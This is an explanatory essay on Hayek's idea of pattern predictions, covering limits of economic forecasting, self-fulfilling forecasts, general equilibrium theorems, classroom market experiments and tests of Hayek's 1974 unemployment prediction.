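When hawks make up more than 40% of the population, doves do better and their share grows, and below 40% the opposite happens. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks, and only 16% of meetings lead to a fight. Restraint can spread even though no animal acts for the good of the species.

No real herd consists of two types of equally strong animals with fixed habits. Rohwer and Rice therefore deny that the model explains why any particular pair of stags did not fight. They write that such models "aim to be explanatory, but do not aim to be explanations." They think the model shows how restraint is compatible with selection among individuals, and so helps biologists understand a pattern found in many species.

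Hands argues that Hayek was defending much the same kind of model, and applies the idea to a textbook account of why prices fall. In that account, new firms enter a competitive market, supply increases, and the price drops. Hardly any real industry meets the model's conditions, because the model assumes that no firm can affect the price. Economists also disagree about how prices fall when supply exceeds demand. Hands considers Walras's account, in which the price adjusts until supply equals demand, impossible as a description of real markets. Someone who wants to know why a particular firm cut its price last March would learn more by finding out who made the decision and why.

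Economists and traders nevertheless keep using the model, and Hands infers that it must capture the general connection between new competitors and lower prices. Continued use is rather weak evidence, since people can hold on to a bad model for a long time. Hands is most confident that Hayek's account resembles Rohwer and Rice's, less confident that a large share of economic models work this way, and least confident that a model can count as explanatory without explaining any actual case.

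The Hawk-Dove game only partly resembles Hayek's standard example, which is a theory that would yield particular predictions if someone filled in the blanks, as Walras's equations would yield every price. Filling in the blanks in the Hawk-Dove game would not predict the outcome of a real fight between stags, because the game is wrong about the animals. It leaves out differences in strength and much else that decides real fights. The soap example fits Hayek's description if soap makers really do compete and only *b* and *d* are unknown. But if every brand has some power over its own price, the equations are closer to the Hawk-Dove game, and an economist who estimated *b* and *d* perfectly might still get the price wrong.

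Hayek's core argument rests on complexity. Hands notes that Hayek also considered how much people and industries differ from one another, and suggests that it might be useful to explore the specific role of these differences. Hands quotes the philosopher John Matthewson, who points out that an Airbus A380 is complex, but engineers can model all A380s precisely because they are nearly identical. Industries and animal species vary much more, so a model that covers all industries or all species must leave out much that matters in each.

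A pattern prediction may leave out the detail someone needs. A warden who finds a foreign water plant in a lake, for example, wants to know whether that plant will take over the lake. Hands discusses Alkistis Elliott-Graves's work on invasive species, the plants and animals that spread where they are not native. Biologists have tried to bring all such invasions into a single framework. Elliott-Graves accepts that the framework lists the possible causes, and so explains invasions in a weak sense, but she expects its predictions to be ambiguous or misleading.

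## The source of the limit: missing data, missing theory or the limits of minds

A warden who cannot tell whether a foreign plant will take over her lake may lack facts about the lake, a theory of which facts matter, or the ability to work out what follows from them. Hayek discussed all three kinds of ignorance. A better observer could overcome some of them more easily than others.

### Hayek's argument, premise by premise

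In his Nobel lecture, Hayek argued from roughly these premises:

1. What happens in a complex order such as a market depends on a very large number of particular facts.
2. An observer cannot ascertain all of these facts.
3. Without all of them, a theory yields only a class of possible outcomes.

It follows that the observer can predict the class but not which of its members will occur.

The claim that market outcomes depend on very many facts is about the market, not the person studying it, so if it is true, it is true for every observer. But some outcomes depend on fewer facts than others. In the soap market, the price after the tax depended on four numbers besides the tax, while the price increase caused by the tax depended on only two. An observer can sometimes get around the limit by asking a question whose answer depends on fewer facts.

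The inference from missing facts to a class of possible outcomes is a matter of logic, so it also holds for everyone. Even an omniscient being could not deduce next month's price of soap from the theory alone, though it would have the data as well. Missing facts leave several outcomes open, however, only if the outcome varies with them.

So it is mainly the second premise that depends on who is observing. Hayek said that the facts behind prices and wages could not be known to the economist "or to any other single brain". The schoolmen he cited thought God knew the mathematical price, so in their view the facts were beyond human reach but could still be known. A network of sensors and computers can collect far more facts than a brain can hold, including some tacit knowledge, but it cannot collect discoveries that nobody has made yet.

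No observer can measure with perfect accuracy, and in some systems small errors grow quickly. Suppose every error in the starting measurements doubles each day, and a prediction is useful until its error reaches one unit. An observer who measures to within a thousandth of a unit can predict about ten days ahead. To predict twenty days ahead, she must measure to within a millionth, and for thirty days, to within a billionth. Better instruments always let her predict further ahead, but each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten days.

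### Too many facts to collect, or too many to compute with?

Hayek was inconsistent about whether calculation is also an obstacle. In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) he wrote that even if someone had recorded all the relevant facts about a single species, there would be too many to compute with. In the 1974 lecture he thought computers could do the calculations and the real difficulty was finding out the facts.

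The two statements concern different tasks. A biologist who wanted to derive the giraffe from Darwin's theory would have to follow millions of animals through millions of years, and the facts about each generation would depend on the one before. An economist who had all the numbers for Walras's equations would have to solve them for a single point in time. Hayek may have thought the second task much easier, but he did not say so.

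Hayek had named both obstacles together much earlier, in *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book on the mind. He wrote that fields such as meteorology and biology have more variables than the human mind can ascertain "or effectively manipulate". He gave the example of a physicist who may fully understand how waves form and travel, yet will probably never predict the shape of the wave that will form at a particular place and moment on the ocean. He called such limits practical and hoped that scientists could keep pushing them back.

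Hayek's 1974 version is more useful against central planning, because it implies that no computer, however fast, could make up for missing facts. But he underestimated the difficulty of the calculation. Shalizi estimated that finding the best plan for the Soviet economy would take a thousand years, even if planners already had all the data. Predicting prices is a different problem, but nobody knows a quick general method for that either. Particular predictions require both collecting the facts and doing the calculation, and progress with one does not guarantee progress with the other.

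Calculation can be a serious obstacle to prediction even when the system is tiny and the observer knows everything about it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. In one of his examples, Rule 30, the first row of cells is white except for one black cell in the middle, and a fixed rule sets the colours in each new row. A cell becomes black if, in the row before, its left neighbour was black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. The rule is simple, but the cells down the middle look random. Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut, so finding the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row takes about as much work as going through all the rows before it. If he is right, a faster computer would reach that row sooner but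 could not skip the steps. Neither data nor theory is missing here, so this is a different limit from Hayek's.

### When the theory itself is incomplete

In his Nobel lecture, Hayek denied that the main difficulty was forming theories. Scott Scheall disagrees in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, using Hayek's own principles to show that a scientist can have too little theory as well as too few facts. He calls these the theory problem and the data problem.

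Scheall imagines a scale for how much a prediction rules out. A statement that rules out nothing has degree 0, and a prediction that rules out every possible event but one has degree 1. A scientist who knows every variable that matters and how they are connected, but none of their values, can make what Scheall calls a mere pattern prediction. Its degree is between 0 and 1 and rises towards 1 as she learns the values.

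Scheall gives no formula for the degree. A simple one that fits his two end points is

degree = (number of outcomes ruled out) / (number of possible outcomes − 1)

If the price of bread can rise, fall or stay the same, a forecast that it will rise rules out two of the three outcomes and has degree 1. If the possible outcomes are instead changes in whole pence from a fall of 10 to a rise of 10, the forecast rules out 11 of 21, so its degree is 11/20, or 0.55. How specific the forecast is therefore depends on how the outcomes are listed. Scheall accepts something similar when he notes that what counts as a full explanation depends on what scientists want to know in a given context.

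The theory problem arises when the scientist does not know all the variables. If she leaves one out, her theory describes only part of the pattern, and she can make only what Scheall calls a partial pattern prediction. If she leaves out too many, she cannot rule out any outcome and the degree falls to 0. An economist who knew how soap makers respond to prices but nothing about buyers could not say whether a tax would raise the price a lot, a little or not at all.

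The market for soap and shower gel shows why complete data would not help. An economist whose theory leaves out gel measures *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* exactly, which are all the numbers her theory needs. She predicts that the tax of 6 pence will raise the price of soap by 3 pence. It rises by 3.2 pence, and the price of gel rises by 0.8 pence. She predicted nothing about gel, which is the missing part that Scheall describes. But she also got the price of soap wrong, so a missing variable can make a prediction false as well as incomplete. If she knew she might have overlooked something, she would give a range instead of an exact figure.

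Scheall finds the theory problem implicit in a 1956 essay in which Hayek warned students of society against specializing too narrowly. Hayek wrote that someone who knows only one discipline can deal adequately with hardly any event in society. A full explanation of a famine, for example, might take economics, plant biology and political history, as well as theories that belong to no existing discipline. Scheall also sees the problem in Hayek's complaint in the early 1930s that Keynes's *Treatise on Money* had no theory of capital. Keynes agreed that a perfected theory would include one, but thought his own theory without it was good enough for his purposes.

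Scheall argues that scientists cannot, in general, use the scale to decide whether to look for more data or more theory. One economist may know that soap and gel affect each other but have no numbers, while another has all the numbers for soap but has never thought about gel. Which of them can rule out more depends on the particular theories and data, and nobody can settle it in the abstract. Some variables also matter more than others. Scheall concludes that prediction is itself a complex phenomenon, of which we can have only an explanation of the principle.

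Scheall (2014), in *A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's "Epistemic Turn"*, suggested that disappointment with his early attempts to explain booms and slumps helped to turn Hayek towards the philosophy of science. Scheall thinks Hayek came to see that the business cycle was too complex for the tools he was using. He describes the limit as a mismatch between the complexity of the phenomena and what people can know, whether of theory or of fact. On this reading, an observer with greater abilities would face a smaller mismatch.

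### Can a mind explain itself?

In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek also argued that explanation has a limit that no progress could remove. He thought of the brain as an apparatus that classifies events, and of an explanation as a model that the brain builds out of its classes. He claimed that any such apparatus must be more complex than the objects it classifies. If so, no apparatus can fully explain an object as complex as itself, and the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

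In his proof, Hayek measured the complexity of an object by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of a classifying apparatus by the number of classes the apparatus has to tell apart, which is always much larger. For example, a machine might sort apples by whether they are red, large or bruised. Each apple has three properties, but there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of apple, so the machine needs eight responses to treat each kind differently. With *n* such properties there are 2ⁿ kinds, or more than a million when *n* is 20. If each property can take *k* values instead of two, there are *k*ⁿ kinds.

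The proof counts the sorting machine's possible responses but the apple's properties, and these are different measures. The machine could have three sensors, each of which turns a switch on or off, giving eight combinations. If an engineer describes the machine the way Hayek described the apple, by listing the respects in which it can vary, she also needs three properties, so by that measure the machine is no more complex than the apple. The proof shows that a classifier needs more possible responses than each object has properties, but this does not stop one brain from explaining another.

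Counting the states of a memory gives a better argument for a similar conclusion. A memory with 100 switches can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states. For 50 of the switches to hold an exact record of the state of all 100, they would need 2¹⁰⁰ different states of their own, but they have only 2⁵⁰. So no system can always keep a complete record of its present state in one part of itself. But an explanation rarely needs such a record. Physiologists, for example, explain how the heart works without listing the position of every molecule in it.

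### Programs that contain their own description

It may seem that nothing could even contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Programmers have long known how to avoid this. They can write a program that prints its own text exactly, and the trick also works in English:

> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

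Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the same instruction. The text in quotation marks is used twice, once as the instruction and once as the material to copy, so there is no endless series of copies. Cells use their DNA in much the same way, as a recipe for building the cell and as something to copy when it divides. Logicians have proved that a program can also be written to obtain its own full description and use it in any further calculation.

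Self-reproducing programs therefore refute the idea that a system must be more complex than anything it can fully describe, but they do not show that a system can predict everything it will do. A program could obtain its own description, use it to predict whether it will print "yes" or "no", and then print the other word. Any prediction it reached would be wrong. If it predicted by running a copy of itself, the copy would run another copy, and the program would never finish. So Hayek's conclusion holds in a weaker form, because a mind might know exactly how it is built and still be unable to foresee all of its own decisions.

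Someone outside the system is in a better position to predict it. An engineer with a faster computer can run a finished program and learn what it will print before the original prints it, as long as she does not feed her answer back into it. Hayek's argument likewise does not rule out a more complex mind explaining ours, although a person reviewing a plan by a far more capable AI would be dealing with a mind more complex than her own. Scientists who work in teams, with computers and written records, may also form a more complex system than any one brain they study.

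Dempsey, in *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, attributes to Hayek the stronger claim that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind. For a machine more complex than the brain, this does not follow from the argument about classification. But Dempsey also emphasizes Hayek's view that each person's way of classifying events grows out of that person's experience, so two people could have identical minds only if they had identical histories. To predict someone's every thought, a machine would then need either a record of their whole life or an extremely detailed picture of the resulting brain. The obstacle would again be missing data.

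It is doubtful whether this matters much for economics. An economist doesn't need to explain how people's brains work to estimate how many of them will stop buying soap when its price rises.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A person who learns what someone has predicted about her can do the opposite. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a published forecast about a market need not defeat itself in this way, even though the whole market can respond to it. If such forecasts always defeated themselves, they would fail even if the forecaster had perfect data and a perfect theory.

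Consider farmers who decide each spring how many potatoes to plant. The higher the price they expect in autumn, the more they plant and the lower the actual price turns out to be. If they expect *P* pence a kilo, the autumn price is

*p* = 60 − *P*/2

Without a published forecast, the farmers expect last year's price of 30 pence, so the price will be 45. A forecaster who keeps her prediction private can correctly predict 45. If she publishes it and the farmers believe her, they plant more and the price is only 37.5. But if she publishes a forecast of 40, it will be correct, because the price will be 60 − 20 = 40.

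Such a forecast exists for a much wider range of markets. In this one, a forecast of 0 would produce a price of 60, and a forecast of 60 would produce a price of 30. If a small change in the forecast never makes the price jump, then somewhere between 0 and 60 the price must pass from above the forecast to below it, and at that point the two are equal. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that the 1954 proof needs only that the price responds continuously to the forecast and stays within bounds. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends the reasoning to many quantities at once. Herbert Simon used the theorem, also in 1954, to show that a published election poll can be correct even if it changes how people vote.

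Continuity affects whether a public forecast can come true. Suppose a radio station can forecast only "jam" or "no jam" on a bridge, and every driver avoids the bridge if the station forecasts a jam and uses it otherwise. Either forecast will be false. If the station instead forecasts the percentage of drivers who will use the bridge, and drivers differ in how much traffic they will tolerate, some figure may well come true.

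Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is getting the private forecast right, which fits Hayek's view that the difficulty lies in obtaining the facts. But a public forecaster needs more facts than a private one, because she also has to know how people will react to her forecast, including how far they believe it. If the farmers expect the average of her forecast and last year's price of 30 pence, the forecast that comes true is 42 pence instead of 40. Palacio-Vera points out that there may therefore be a correct public forecast that the forecaster never finds.

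She might find it by trial and error if conditions stayed the same. Suppose she publishes 45 in the first year and then, each spring, forecasts the previous autumn's price. The price will be 37.5, then 41.25, then about 39.4, gradually approaching 40. If farmers responded much more strongly, each forecast would miss by more than the last, as happened to the planning board that adjusted the price of coal too sharply. Farmers who have seen several wrong forecasts may also stop believing them, which would change the forecast she needs to find.

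Jordan (1980) found a further limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In his model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

Publishing a forecast can also make prediction easier. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route to avoid traffic are hermits, while depositors who rush to a bank because they think others will are trackers. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public prediction can be correct even when no correct private one is possible. For example, a trusted forecaster can cause a bank run by predicting one.

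## Testing pattern predictions: do they forbid enough to be checked?

Critics of the Austrian school have long suspected that pattern predictions let economists avoid admitting mistakes. A forecast that a bank will fail on Friday can be checked by Saturday. But a forecaster who says only that a bank with nervous depositors is in danger of a run may never have to admit she was wrong, because whenever a bank survives, she can say its depositors were not nervous enough.

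### The charge that nothing could refute them

In 1938 T. W. Hutchison complained that economists relied on statements that no conceivable observation could contradict. Mark Blaug wrote in *The Methodology of Economics* (1980) that most economists had since accepted Popper's standard in principle but seldom tried to refute their own theories. The complaint applies more easily to Mises, who claimed certainty for his conclusions, but it also bears on Hayek. Without numbers for how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price, the economist who predicted the effect of a 6-pence tax on soap is right whether the price rises by a tenth of a penny or by 5.9 pence. If it rises by 12 pence, she can say that the sellers were not really competing.

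The width of her range is the smaller weakness, because a fall in the price would still contradict her and she can narrow the range with more data. The condition about competition is a bigger problem, because an economist who decides afterwards whether it held can excuse any result. She can prevent this by stating in advance how many sellers there must be and how she will count them.

Some Austrians went further than Hayek and doubted that statistics could establish any general laws. Israel Kirzner, in an essay on the school's method at Econlib, wrote that past choices would not yield any pattern that "may be safely extrapolated" into universal theorems. Hayek, however, thought that observations could refute an economic theory. Caldwell (2009), in *A skirmish in the Popper wars*, looks back on his dispute with Hutchison over how Hayek's ideas on method related to those of Popper and Mises.

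Hayek admitted, in a remark John Gray quotes in Econlib, that it is "undoubtedly a drawback" to work with theories that only very complex statements can refute. The predictions of such theories have little content, but he thought that in some fields economists could get more only by claiming things that were false. In his Nobel lecture, he said he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exact knowledge. Moldoveanu, in *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, describes this as a hard choice between insight and the ability to test a theory point by point.

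That is a good answer to someone who wants a number for its own sake, but not to someone who asks how Hayek knows that his imperfect knowledge is true. A theory that rules out very little will survive most tests whether it is true or false. Hayek acknowledged in the same lecture that complexity makes explanations harder to test, and bad ones therefore harder to get rid of.

### Two verdicts from Scheall

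Scott Scheall has both defended and attacked Hayek on this point. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* he points out that no observation can force anyone to give up a theory, even a simple one. The discovery of black swans in Australia seemed to refute the claim that all swans are white, but a stubborn believer could have replied that the Australian climate makes bird watchers see black as white and white as black. Economists who make such excuses are doing what any scientist could do. Scheall concludes, much as Hayek did in 1955, that a pattern prediction is falsifiable if it rules out even one event.

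Scheall is much harsher in *Slaves of the defunct*, where he argues that Hayek was wrong to call pattern predictions testable even in a limited sense, and that Hayek's and Keynes's theories of booms and slumps are too incomplete to yield even pattern predictions. One of his examples is Functional Finance, the economist Abba Lerner's programme based on Keynes's ideas. Lerner wanted governments to adjust taxes and spending until total spending was just enough to buy, at current prices, everything that people willing to work could produce. If a government tries this and unemployment persists, Lerner's followers can say that officials misjudged the state of the economy or how much each extra dollar would add to incomes, or carried out the policy badly. Scheall thinks that even unemployment and inflation together need not make them give up. He adds in a footnote that he was once a "true-believing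 Hayekian", and began to doubt his reasons when he noticed that economists arguing about the events of this century almost never conceded anything.

His two verdicts are easier to reconcile if one asks whether the excuse for a failed prediction can be checked. Anyone can check the excuse that there was only one soap maker by counting, but nobody can check the excuse that the government spent too little unless someone said beforehand how much would be enough. How testable a pattern prediction is therefore depends more on whether people can check its conditions without looking at the result than on how much detail it leaves open.

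Hands's defence of Hayek makes pattern predictions harder to test. He suggests that a model need not explain any actual case. If he is right, a case that doesn't fit cannot refute the model, and critics need some other way to show that it is wrong.

### How little Walras's equations rule out

Hayek assumed that his standard example, Walras's equations for all markets, rules something out. In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the usual assumptions about individuals rule out very little.

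Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount there is. Write *z*₁ for the excess demand for the first good and *p*₁ for its price, and so on up to the *n*th good. If every person chooses the best basket she can afford, total excess demand always has two properties. Doubling every price changes nothing, because everyone's income doubles too. And since people spend exactly what they earn, the values of all the excess demands add up to zero:

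*p*₁*z*₁ + *p*₂*z*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*z*ₙ = 0

Any continuous functions with these two properties, however strange their shapes, are the total excess demands of some imaginary economy of sensible consumers, so long as no price comes too close to zero. The economy needs no more consumers than goods. So from the fact that everyone chooses sensibly, an economist can infer almost nothing beyond these two properties about how the market as a whole responds to prices.

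A small example shows what can go wrong. Farmers own 100 kilos of potatoes and bakers own 100 loaves. The farmers always eat three kilos of potatoes with each loaf, and the bakers always eat three loaves with each kilo of potatoes.

| Price of a kilo of potatoes | Farmers offer | Bakers want |
|---|---|---|
| Half a loaf | 40 kilos | 29 kilos |
| One loaf | 25 kilos | 25 kilos |
| Two loaves | 14 kilos | 20 kilos |

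Supply equals demand when a kilo of potatoes costs one loaf. If the price doubles, the bakers want fewer potatoes. But the farmers are now richer, and they spend part of their new wealth on eating their own crop. They offer so much less that there is a shortage. If shortages push prices up, as Walras supposed, the price will keep moving away from one loaf instead of settling there, even though everyone is acting rationally.

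This can also happen with real people. In 2004 Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues set up a laboratory economy with three goods, based on a design by the mathematical economist Herbert Scarf in which Walras's rule makes prices circle the equilibrium forever. The prices their volunteers agreed on also circled the equilibrium.

The theorem weakens Hayek's claim, in his tin example, that a shortage raises the price and the higher price ends the shortage. This follows only if people choose sensibly and a change in the price doesn't greatly alter the incomes of the people who use the good. The second assumption is safe for soap, because people spend only a tiny part of their income on it, and fairly safe for tin outside the towns that mine it. It is much less safe for labour, because wages are most people's income. This matters for Hayek's explanation of unemployment, which was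 about wages.

The theorem establishes that such economies are possible, but not that they are common. Hayek had already given a partial answer in 1937, when he wrote that the tendency towards equilibrium is a claim about the world that economists cannot deduce by logic. If he was right, they have to find out by observation whether the tendency exists.

### What can be tested when incomes are known

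Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that Walras's theory does rule out some observations if an economist knows prices, each person's income and the total quantity of each good. The economist does not need to know what each person bought.

Suppose Ann and Ben live on an island with fish and coconuts. In the first year there are 3 fish and 10 coconuts, and a fish costs £1 and a coconut £2. In the second year there are 10 fish and 3 coconuts, and a fish costs £2 and a coconut £1. Ann has £12 to spend each year and Ben has £11.

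There were only 3 fish to buy in the first year, so Ann must have spent at least £9 on coconuts. Whatever her exact basket was, it would have cost her at most £10.50 at the second year's prices. Similarly, her second basket would have cost at most £10.50 at the first year's prices. Each year she could have afforded the other year's basket with money to spare, but she chose something else. She must therefore have preferred each basket to the other, so if her tastes did not change, the theory is false.

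The figures look odd because in both years the scarce good is the cheap one, which the theory rules out here. But an economist who did not know the incomes could not conclude that the figures contradict the theory, because Ann might have owned everything in the first year and Ben everything in the second.

The test is weaker in practice than the island example suggests. It assumes that tastes stay the same and that the figures are exact. When everyone gets richer each year, people usually could not have afforded this year's basket last year, so their choices cannot contradict the theory.

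### Markets in a classroom

Vernon Smith took a more direct approach by creating markets and watching them. He began in 1956 with his students at Purdue University and published the results in 1962. His first market had eleven buyers and eleven sellers. Each buyer received a card showing the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least she could accept. The figures ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Buyers and sellers called out offers until someone accepted, an arrangement called a double auction, and they repeated the exercise for several rounds.

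Smith, who had written the cards, could calculate that supply equalled demand at $2.00, with six units sold. None of the students could have calculated this price, yet their average price went from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth.

The result supports Hayek's view that people can coordinate without sharing what they know. The test was also much stricter than he thought economists could usually hope for, because the experimenter had all the data and could make a particular prediction. Experimenters can check the theory in a laboratory only because the laboratory removes the problem of missing data that led Hayek to pattern predictions.

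In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how clever the traders have to be. They replaced people with computer programs that made random offers between 1 and 200, and measured each market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a buyer values a unit at £3 and a seller can make it for £1, they gain £2 between them by trading. Programs that could make any offer in that range achieved between about half and nine tenths of the possible gains, depending on the market. When Gode and Sunder barred the programs from trading at a loss, the programs achieved at least 97% in all five markets, about as much as human traders.

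A program that may bid up to 180 will often outbid one that may go no higher than 60, so the units tend to go to the buyers who value them most, even though no program is designed to produce this result. It comes mostly from the rules of the auction and the limits on each trader. But Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later found that the random programs' average price can be far from the equilibrium price when the supply and demand curves are lopsided.

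Because the pattern appears whether the traders are students or random programs, an economist can predict it without knowing much about any of them, which is encouraging for Hayek. But it is awkward for him that a successful prediction is therefore poor evidence for any particular account of how people think.

Smith's design has since become a routine classroom exercise. Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times* reports that economists there analysed 2,000 market experiments from MobLab, an online teaching platform, and "always got the same results." The data cover 9,023 rounds of trading from 2013 to 2017. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and theory predicted a price between 110 and 114. Across all the markets, the first price in a round was on average 15% above the prediction and the last was 1.7% above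 it. Final prices differed little between countries.

"Always" is too strong for the other results. Students achieved 81.5% of the possible gains on average, from 73% in England to 86% in Spain, and traded about 10% less than predicted. Most classes played only one or two rounds, and most students earned no money from their trades. Within a round, prices moved up and down almost as they would among random programs, but unlike those programs, the students learned from one round to the next.

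One prediction clearly failed on the same platform. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the first should offer next to nothing and the second should accept, but the most common offer was half. Marginal Revolution's *The Supply and Demand Model Predicts Behavior in Thousands of Experiments* (2020) notes that people depart from this prediction in much the same way around the world. In the double auction, it says, "the market is intelligent even when the traders are not," but a two-person game has no such market to correct the players.

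### When traders can resell

In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams changed one thing about the double auction, and the expected pattern often did not appear. Their traders bought and sold a share that lasted for 15 rounds. In a typical market, the share paid a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents after each round, each equally likely, for an average of 24 cents. After the last round it was worthless. The traders knew all this. A share was therefore worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, in the first round, and its value fell by 24 cents each round after that.

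Economists expected prices to follow this value down. In 14 of the 22 experiments, prices instead rose well above it and later crashed. Prices stayed closer to the value when the same people returned to play again.

A buyer in Smith's first market valued the good at the amount on his card and could not resell it. A share can be resold in the next round, so its price also depends on what traders expect one another to pay. The prediction about supply and demand therefore also requires that people buy things to use rather than to resell. Economists can check that condition in advance, but many of the most important markets, including those for shares and houses, do not meet it.

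Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported in 2025 that when language models traded with one another in the same experiment, they mostly kept the price near the value of the remaining dividends, with only slight bubbles. The models' strategies also varied less than people's do. These results may not tell us much about markets in general, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the 1988 experiment and the correct way to value the share. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones might behave differently.

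### Hayek's prediction of 1974

Hayek made a pattern prediction in his Nobel lecture that could be checked only several years later. Governments had kept unemployment down by letting spending and the quantity of money grow. Hayek argued that the new money drew workers into jobs that could last only as long as the quantity of money kept growing, or perhaps only as long as its growth kept accelerating. He concluded that substantial unemployment was "bound to occur" as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. He did not say how much unemployment there would be or how long it would last.

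The broad record fits the prediction that unemployment rises when inflation stops accelerating. American consumer prices rose by 13.5% in 1980, after which the central bank's tight control of money brought inflation down to 3.2% in 1983. Unemployment rose from an average of 5.8% in 1979 to 10.8% at the end of 1982. In Britain, inflation fell from 18% to under 5% between 1980 and 1983, while unemployment more than doubled from its 1979 level to over 11%. The timing fits less well, because American unemployment was already rising in 1980, when inflation was at its peak. Inflation also fell steeply in both countries, so these years do not show whether merely ending the acceleration would have been enough to raise unemployment.

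Other economists had predicted the same thing. Milton Friedman said in 1967 that a government could hold unemployment below its "natural rate" only by letting inflation accelerate, and that unemployment would rise again when the acceleration stopped. Many Keynesians also expected disinflation to raise unemployment, and some estimated the size of the effect. In 1978 Arthur Okun collected estimates from several statistical models and found that, on average, they predicted a loss of 10% of a year's output for each percentage point reduction in inflation. N. Gregory Mankiw's textbook puts the actual loss in the early 1980s at about 3% of a year's output per point, so Okun's figure was far too high. Hayek's prediction can't be tested this way because he gave no figure.

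The early 1980s were most embarrassing for economists who had expected disinflation to do little economic damage. Thomas Sargent had argued that inflation could fall with little loss of jobs if people believed that the government would stop printing money. His supporters could still explain the job losses by saying that people had not believed it.

So the episode does little to favour Hayek over Friedman or Okun. Nicolai Foss made a similar point in a 2007 discussion at Organizations and Markets, *What Does Austrian Economics Predict?*, writing that many predictions people credit to the Austrian school are not unique to it. Another reader, Paul Jaminet, proposed the economic failure of socialism as a better candidate, since Mises and Hayek were almost alone in predicting it. That prediction rules out a planned economy that keeps doing as well as a market one. But it came without a date, and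 the Soviet economy grew quickly in the 1950s, so for decades both sides could claim that events supported them.

Hayek said his theory of unemployment would be false if wages rose generally while the quantity of money stayed constant and no unemployment followed. This is difficult to observe because governments have hardly ever held the quantity of money constant. The test would not distinguish his theory from Keynes's, since Keynes would also have expected higher wages to reduce employment if the quantity of money stayed constant. It also relies on economy-wide totals, which Hayek distrusted.

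Economists can test Hayek's mismatch theory of unemployment statistically without knowing the right wages, although he thought this was impossible. When spending shifts from textiles to building, as in the earlier example, builders have vacancies that the unemployed textile workers cannot yet fill. If total spending falls instead and both industries cut jobs, people are out of work but there are no vacancies. Economists can therefore test the theory by checking whether vacancies rise or fall when unemployment rises.

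David Lilien reported in 1982 that American unemployment was higher in years when some industries were growing much faster than others, as Hayek would have expected. But Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz pointed out in 1986 that a fall in total spending would produce the same pattern, because building and manufacturing shrink more in a slump than other industries. They then used job advertisements to measure vacancies and found that vacancies fell when unemployment rose. This is evidence against mismatch as the main cause of those slumps, although new money could still have made the mismatch worse.

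A later episode fits the 1974 pattern badly. American inflation accelerated after 2020, following a very large increase in the money supply. It reached 9.1% in June 2022 and was down to 3% a year later, yet unemployment was 3.6% in both months. Keynesians had trouble with this too. Lawrence Summers had said in 2022 that bringing inflation under control might take a year of 10% unemployment. A follower of Hayek could reply that the boom was too short to draw many workers into the wrong jobs. That may be true, but Hayek never said how long a boom has to last.

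## Deciding from patterns: when is knowing the kind of outcome enough?

Hayek gave no figure in 1974 for the unemployment he expected, but he thought his prediction was enough to condemn the policy of letting the money supply grow ever faster. Whether a prediction is enough depends on the decision, what the person making it wants to achieve, and how well the prediction has stood up to tests.

### The gardener and the craftsman

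At the end of his Nobel lecture, Hayek contrasted two ways of using knowledge. A craftsman shapes every part of his work, as a cabinetmaker does when he measures an alcove and cuts each board to fit it. A gardener can choose a sunny spot, improve the soil and water the bed, and then expect her beans to climb a pole, but she doesn't know where any leaf will grow. Hayek wanted governments to work like the gardener and "to cultivate a growth by providing the appropriate environment."

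In a market order, the environment consists largely of rules about things like property, contracts and fraud. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982; second volume first published in 1976), Hayek compared such rules to the pocket knife a walker takes on a tour. She packs it because walkers often need a knife, not because she has a particular use in mind. If she knew exactly what would happen on the way, she could bring better tools.

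Pattern predictions are useful for this kind of work. In a passage from his 1964 essay, quoted by John Gray in Econlib, Hayek wrote that if we know which conditions produce a pattern, we can create them. He added that the market's pattern maximizes output "in a certain sense", a sense he later explained in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. Suppose the people of an island can make 100 loaves a day, 100 bottles of medicine, or any mixture that adds up to 100. A market that works well brings them close to 100 instead of, say, 70. But 90 loaves and 10 bottles reach the maximum just as 50 of each do, and which mixture the islanders get depends on who has money to spend. Hayek saw no way to rank the two mixtures unless everyone agreed on how important each need was.

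### When it is better not to act

A pattern prediction can also be enough to rule a policy out. In the earlier bread example, the price settles at 20 pence and the bakers sell 80 loaves a day. Suppose a minister who wants people to have more bread proposes a maximum price of 15 pence. People would want 90 loaves, but the bakers would make only 60. An adviser who knows none of these numbers can still predict that a maximum below the market price will leave fewer loaves on sale, which is enough reason to reject the proposal if the minister's only aim is more bread.

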